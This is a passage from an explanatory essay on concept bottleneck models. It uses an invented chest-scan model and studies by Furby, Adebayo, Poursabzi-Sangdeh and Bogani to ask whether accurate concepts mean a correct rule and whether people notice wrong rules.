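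| The layer combines the values correctly | An intended rule to compare with, and tests on unseen combinations |

An example from Huang and colleagues shows why a concept value may not mean what its name suggests. When they masked parts of a photo of a green violetear, a hummingbird, the scores for several concepts describing those parts went up instead of down. Two of the four concepts shown became wrong, but the model still predicted the right species.

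The claim about correctness is the easiest to overlook, because some definitions of interpretability don't require correctness. But people who use explanations tend to need it. A doctor who reads "no scan, because there is no nodule" will probably take this as a medical reason, not just a description of the model's arithmetic.

### The case for readable mistakes

The best defence of these models is that a wrong rule still counts as a success if people can read it. An ordinary neural network trained on the same patients could make the same mistake, and nobody would find it by reading millions of weights. In the chest model, a doctor can see the zero next to "swollen lymph nodes" and ask for it to be changed to a 2. The model then gives the right answer for all four kinds of patient.

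Even if nobody reads the weights in advance, a doctor can trace the first known error to either the concepts or the rule. When a patient with swollen lymph nodes goes home without a scan, the doctor can check that both concept values are right and conclude that the rule is wrong. This works best when the concepts are accurate, so here concept accuracy does help in finding a wrong rule.

Some evidence suggests that people can make such repairs. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with models similar to concept bottleneck models. The correlations between concepts had changed since training, and participants chose which concepts to remove. Their choices worked better than random removal and almost as well as further training. But the participants knew their job was to remove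 something, whereas a doctor using the chest model isn't prompted to do so.

One reply to the defence is that real inference layers have many more than two weights. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, and the bird models have 112. Knab and colleagues point out that many papers report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts. This favours larger concept sets, which often improve accuracy but make models harder to read.

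A second problem is that an expert may see the wrong weight and accept it. Different splits of weight between correlated concepts can give the same training predictions, so a zero weight doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is medically irrelevant. A doctor could reasonably take the zero for swollen lymph nodes to mean that they add no information beyond the nodule, which is true for every patient in the training data.

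Explanations of ordinary cases don't help much either, because a doctor could review a thousand routine patients and agree with the recommendation every time. The doctor would see a hint of the wrong rule only in patients with both findings, and only if the display showed how much each finding contributed.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured a similar problem in ordinary image classifiers. They trained some models to rely on a misleading signal, such as a hospital tag on an x-ray, and compared them with normal models. One explanation method they tested, TCAV, estimates how strongly a trained network's prediction depends on a concept that the user names. When they tested only legitimate concepts, the two kinds of model did not differ significantly in their scores, but TCAV did detect the tag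 when they tested for it by name.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* partly disagrees.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a trained classifier could use heat maps of ordinary images to detect, with very high certainty, whether a model depended on a misleading signal. But the heat maps contained no obvious sign that a person could use. Concept-based explanations did worst, helping only on images that contained the signal.

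Neither experiment used concept bottleneck models, whose weights people can inspect even before an unusual case comes up. The results apply more directly to users who see only the explanation of each case.

### Do people notice wrong rules?

The closest evidence comes from an older study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The features came from a table, so the study had no equivalent of a misread concept.

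The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. The rule was readable but failed on an unusual combination of accurate inputs. People who saw the two-feature model's weights best predicted its output, but people who saw weights corrected the inflated price less than people who saw none.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. When they added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the gap between the two groups essentially disappeared. People who saw all eight weights also found it hardest to predict the model's output, which suggests that even eight weights can be a lot to take in. The participants were not property experts, and an expert might have spotted the unusual apartment without a note.

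Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people would reject a faulty model. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With TCAV explanations, people who had been warned about misleading signals gave the faulty model a median score of 2. Without the warning, the median was 3, and the researchers concluded that these users did not reliably reject the model. With no explanation, the median was 4 in both groups. This supports the defence of readable mistakes, but mainly for people who already know what to look for.

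The largest study of actual concept bottleneck models, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), tested 705 people on two tasks. Of these, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items. The models used six concepts and were right on eight of the ten. The table shows how often people were right.

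| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

On emails the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. So showing concepts can help people resist a wrong answer. But the study didn't separate errors caused by misread concepts from errors caused by the rule, and participants weren't asked to judge the rule.

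More than a third of the people who could change concepts never changed any. In the sparrow task, people changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. As in the driving example, correcting wrongly detected concepts rarely exposes a wrong rule. To find the fault in the chest model, a doctor would have to take a patient with both findings and switch off a nodule that is really there.

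Furby and colleagues saw more exploration in two smaller studies. In one, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that used 22 concepts. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to concept values, and about half of these looked like experiments with the model rather than corrections. Only 14 of the 93 changed the predicted diagnosis. Participants who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

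In the other study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing concepts improved their play, but changing them made no significant difference. Across both studies, people's changes mostly made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's predictions. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighed the concepts differently from the people. Either a wrong rule or leakage would produce this pattern.

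None of these studies put a known error in the rule of a concept bottleneck model with accurate concepts and counted how many people found it. Blackjack would suit such an experiment because the training labels came from a published strategy guide, so researchers could change the guide's advice for one rare hand and see who notices. For now, the evidence that experts will find readable mistakes is largely indirect. Knab and colleagues add that studies citing debugging as a benefit often simulate the user.

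### When a wrong rule is good enough

A rule only has to be right about the patients it is applied to. If the hospital's clinic accepts only people whose family doctor has already found a nodule, the chest model's rule gives the same result as the doctors' rule for every patient there, so rewriting the model's rule to match the doctors' would not change any results at that clinic.

This argument holds while the clinic's patients have only the combinations that the model handles correctly, and someone has to check that they do. If the clinic starts to accept referrals for swollen lymph nodes, the model becomes dangerous without any change to its weights. Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem if patients with swollen lymph nodes alone are rare.

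If the concepts are accurate, the hospital can list the combinations in the training data and send any patient with a new combination to a doctor. The apartment experiments suggest that flagging the new combination would also help the doctor notice the problem. This safeguard is easy to use with two concepts, but with 21, many harmless combinations would be new, and doctors might start to ignore the flags. It also fails if the extractor has learned to infer a nodule from swollen lymph nodes, because the new combination then looks like a familiar one.

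A rule that is good enough for predictions may still be bad for teaching. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Das and colleagues in which people played games without help, then with concept-based explanations, then without help again. The explanations improved their later unaided play, so people learn from them. A trainee who learned from the chest model that swollen lymph nodes don't matter could apply that belief at another hospital.

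### When the learned rule is better than the experts'

Experts can be wrong too, and a difference between their rule and the model's may reveal something they missed. Suppose the training labels record which patients turned out to have cancer, rather than whom the doctors chose to scan. If the data included 5,000 patients with swollen lymph nodes alone, and hardly any had cancer, the model's zero weight on swollen lymph nodes would be a good reason to reconsider the doctors' rule.

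In the invented case, the data include no such patients. A weight of 2 on lymph nodes would have fitted the labels as well as the learned weight of zero, so the zero is not a finding about lymph nodes. We can claim that a learned rule improves on the experts' rule only where the data contain the disputed combination and the labels come from something other than the experts' own judgement. A model trained on the doctors' decisions can at best reproduce them consistently.

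Outcomes can also be misleading. If doctors treat patients with a certain condition early, those patients may do better than average, and a model could learn that the condition is a sign of low risk. That rule would predict outcomes well under current care, but it would be a very bad reason to stop treating these patients early.

Still, people in the apartment experiments would on average have done better to follow the model on ordinary apartments, because their own estimates were less accurate than its predictions. An expert who tries to correct every surprising weight could easily make a model worse. It is safer to test the disputed combination on new cases with known outcomes before changing the rule.

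### What accurate concepts are good for

High concept accuracy is most useful as a reason to keep the extractor when the rule has to change. If the hospital decides to scan only patients with both findings, engineers can write that rule and attach it to the same extractor without new training images. Knab and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, in which people define entirely new classes by writing a new mapping from concepts to labels. They consider it an open question whether current models can support this reliably, especially when the data change or the concept list is incomplete.

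A concept extractor with high average accuracy can still be unreliable when reused with a new rule. If each concept is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a rule that depends on five concepts gets at least one wrong value for about 14% of patients. The extractor may also detect one concept badly despite the high average, which may not have mattered under the old rule. Engineers should therefore check the accuracy of each concept the new rule uses, on the patients it will be applied to, and round the concept values if the old inference layer relied on leakage.

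With those checks, concept accuracy supports claims about what the extractor detects and helps people trace a known error to the rule. It is not evidence that the rule is correct, that an explanation is complete, or that a user will notice a wrong rule or an incomplete explanation.
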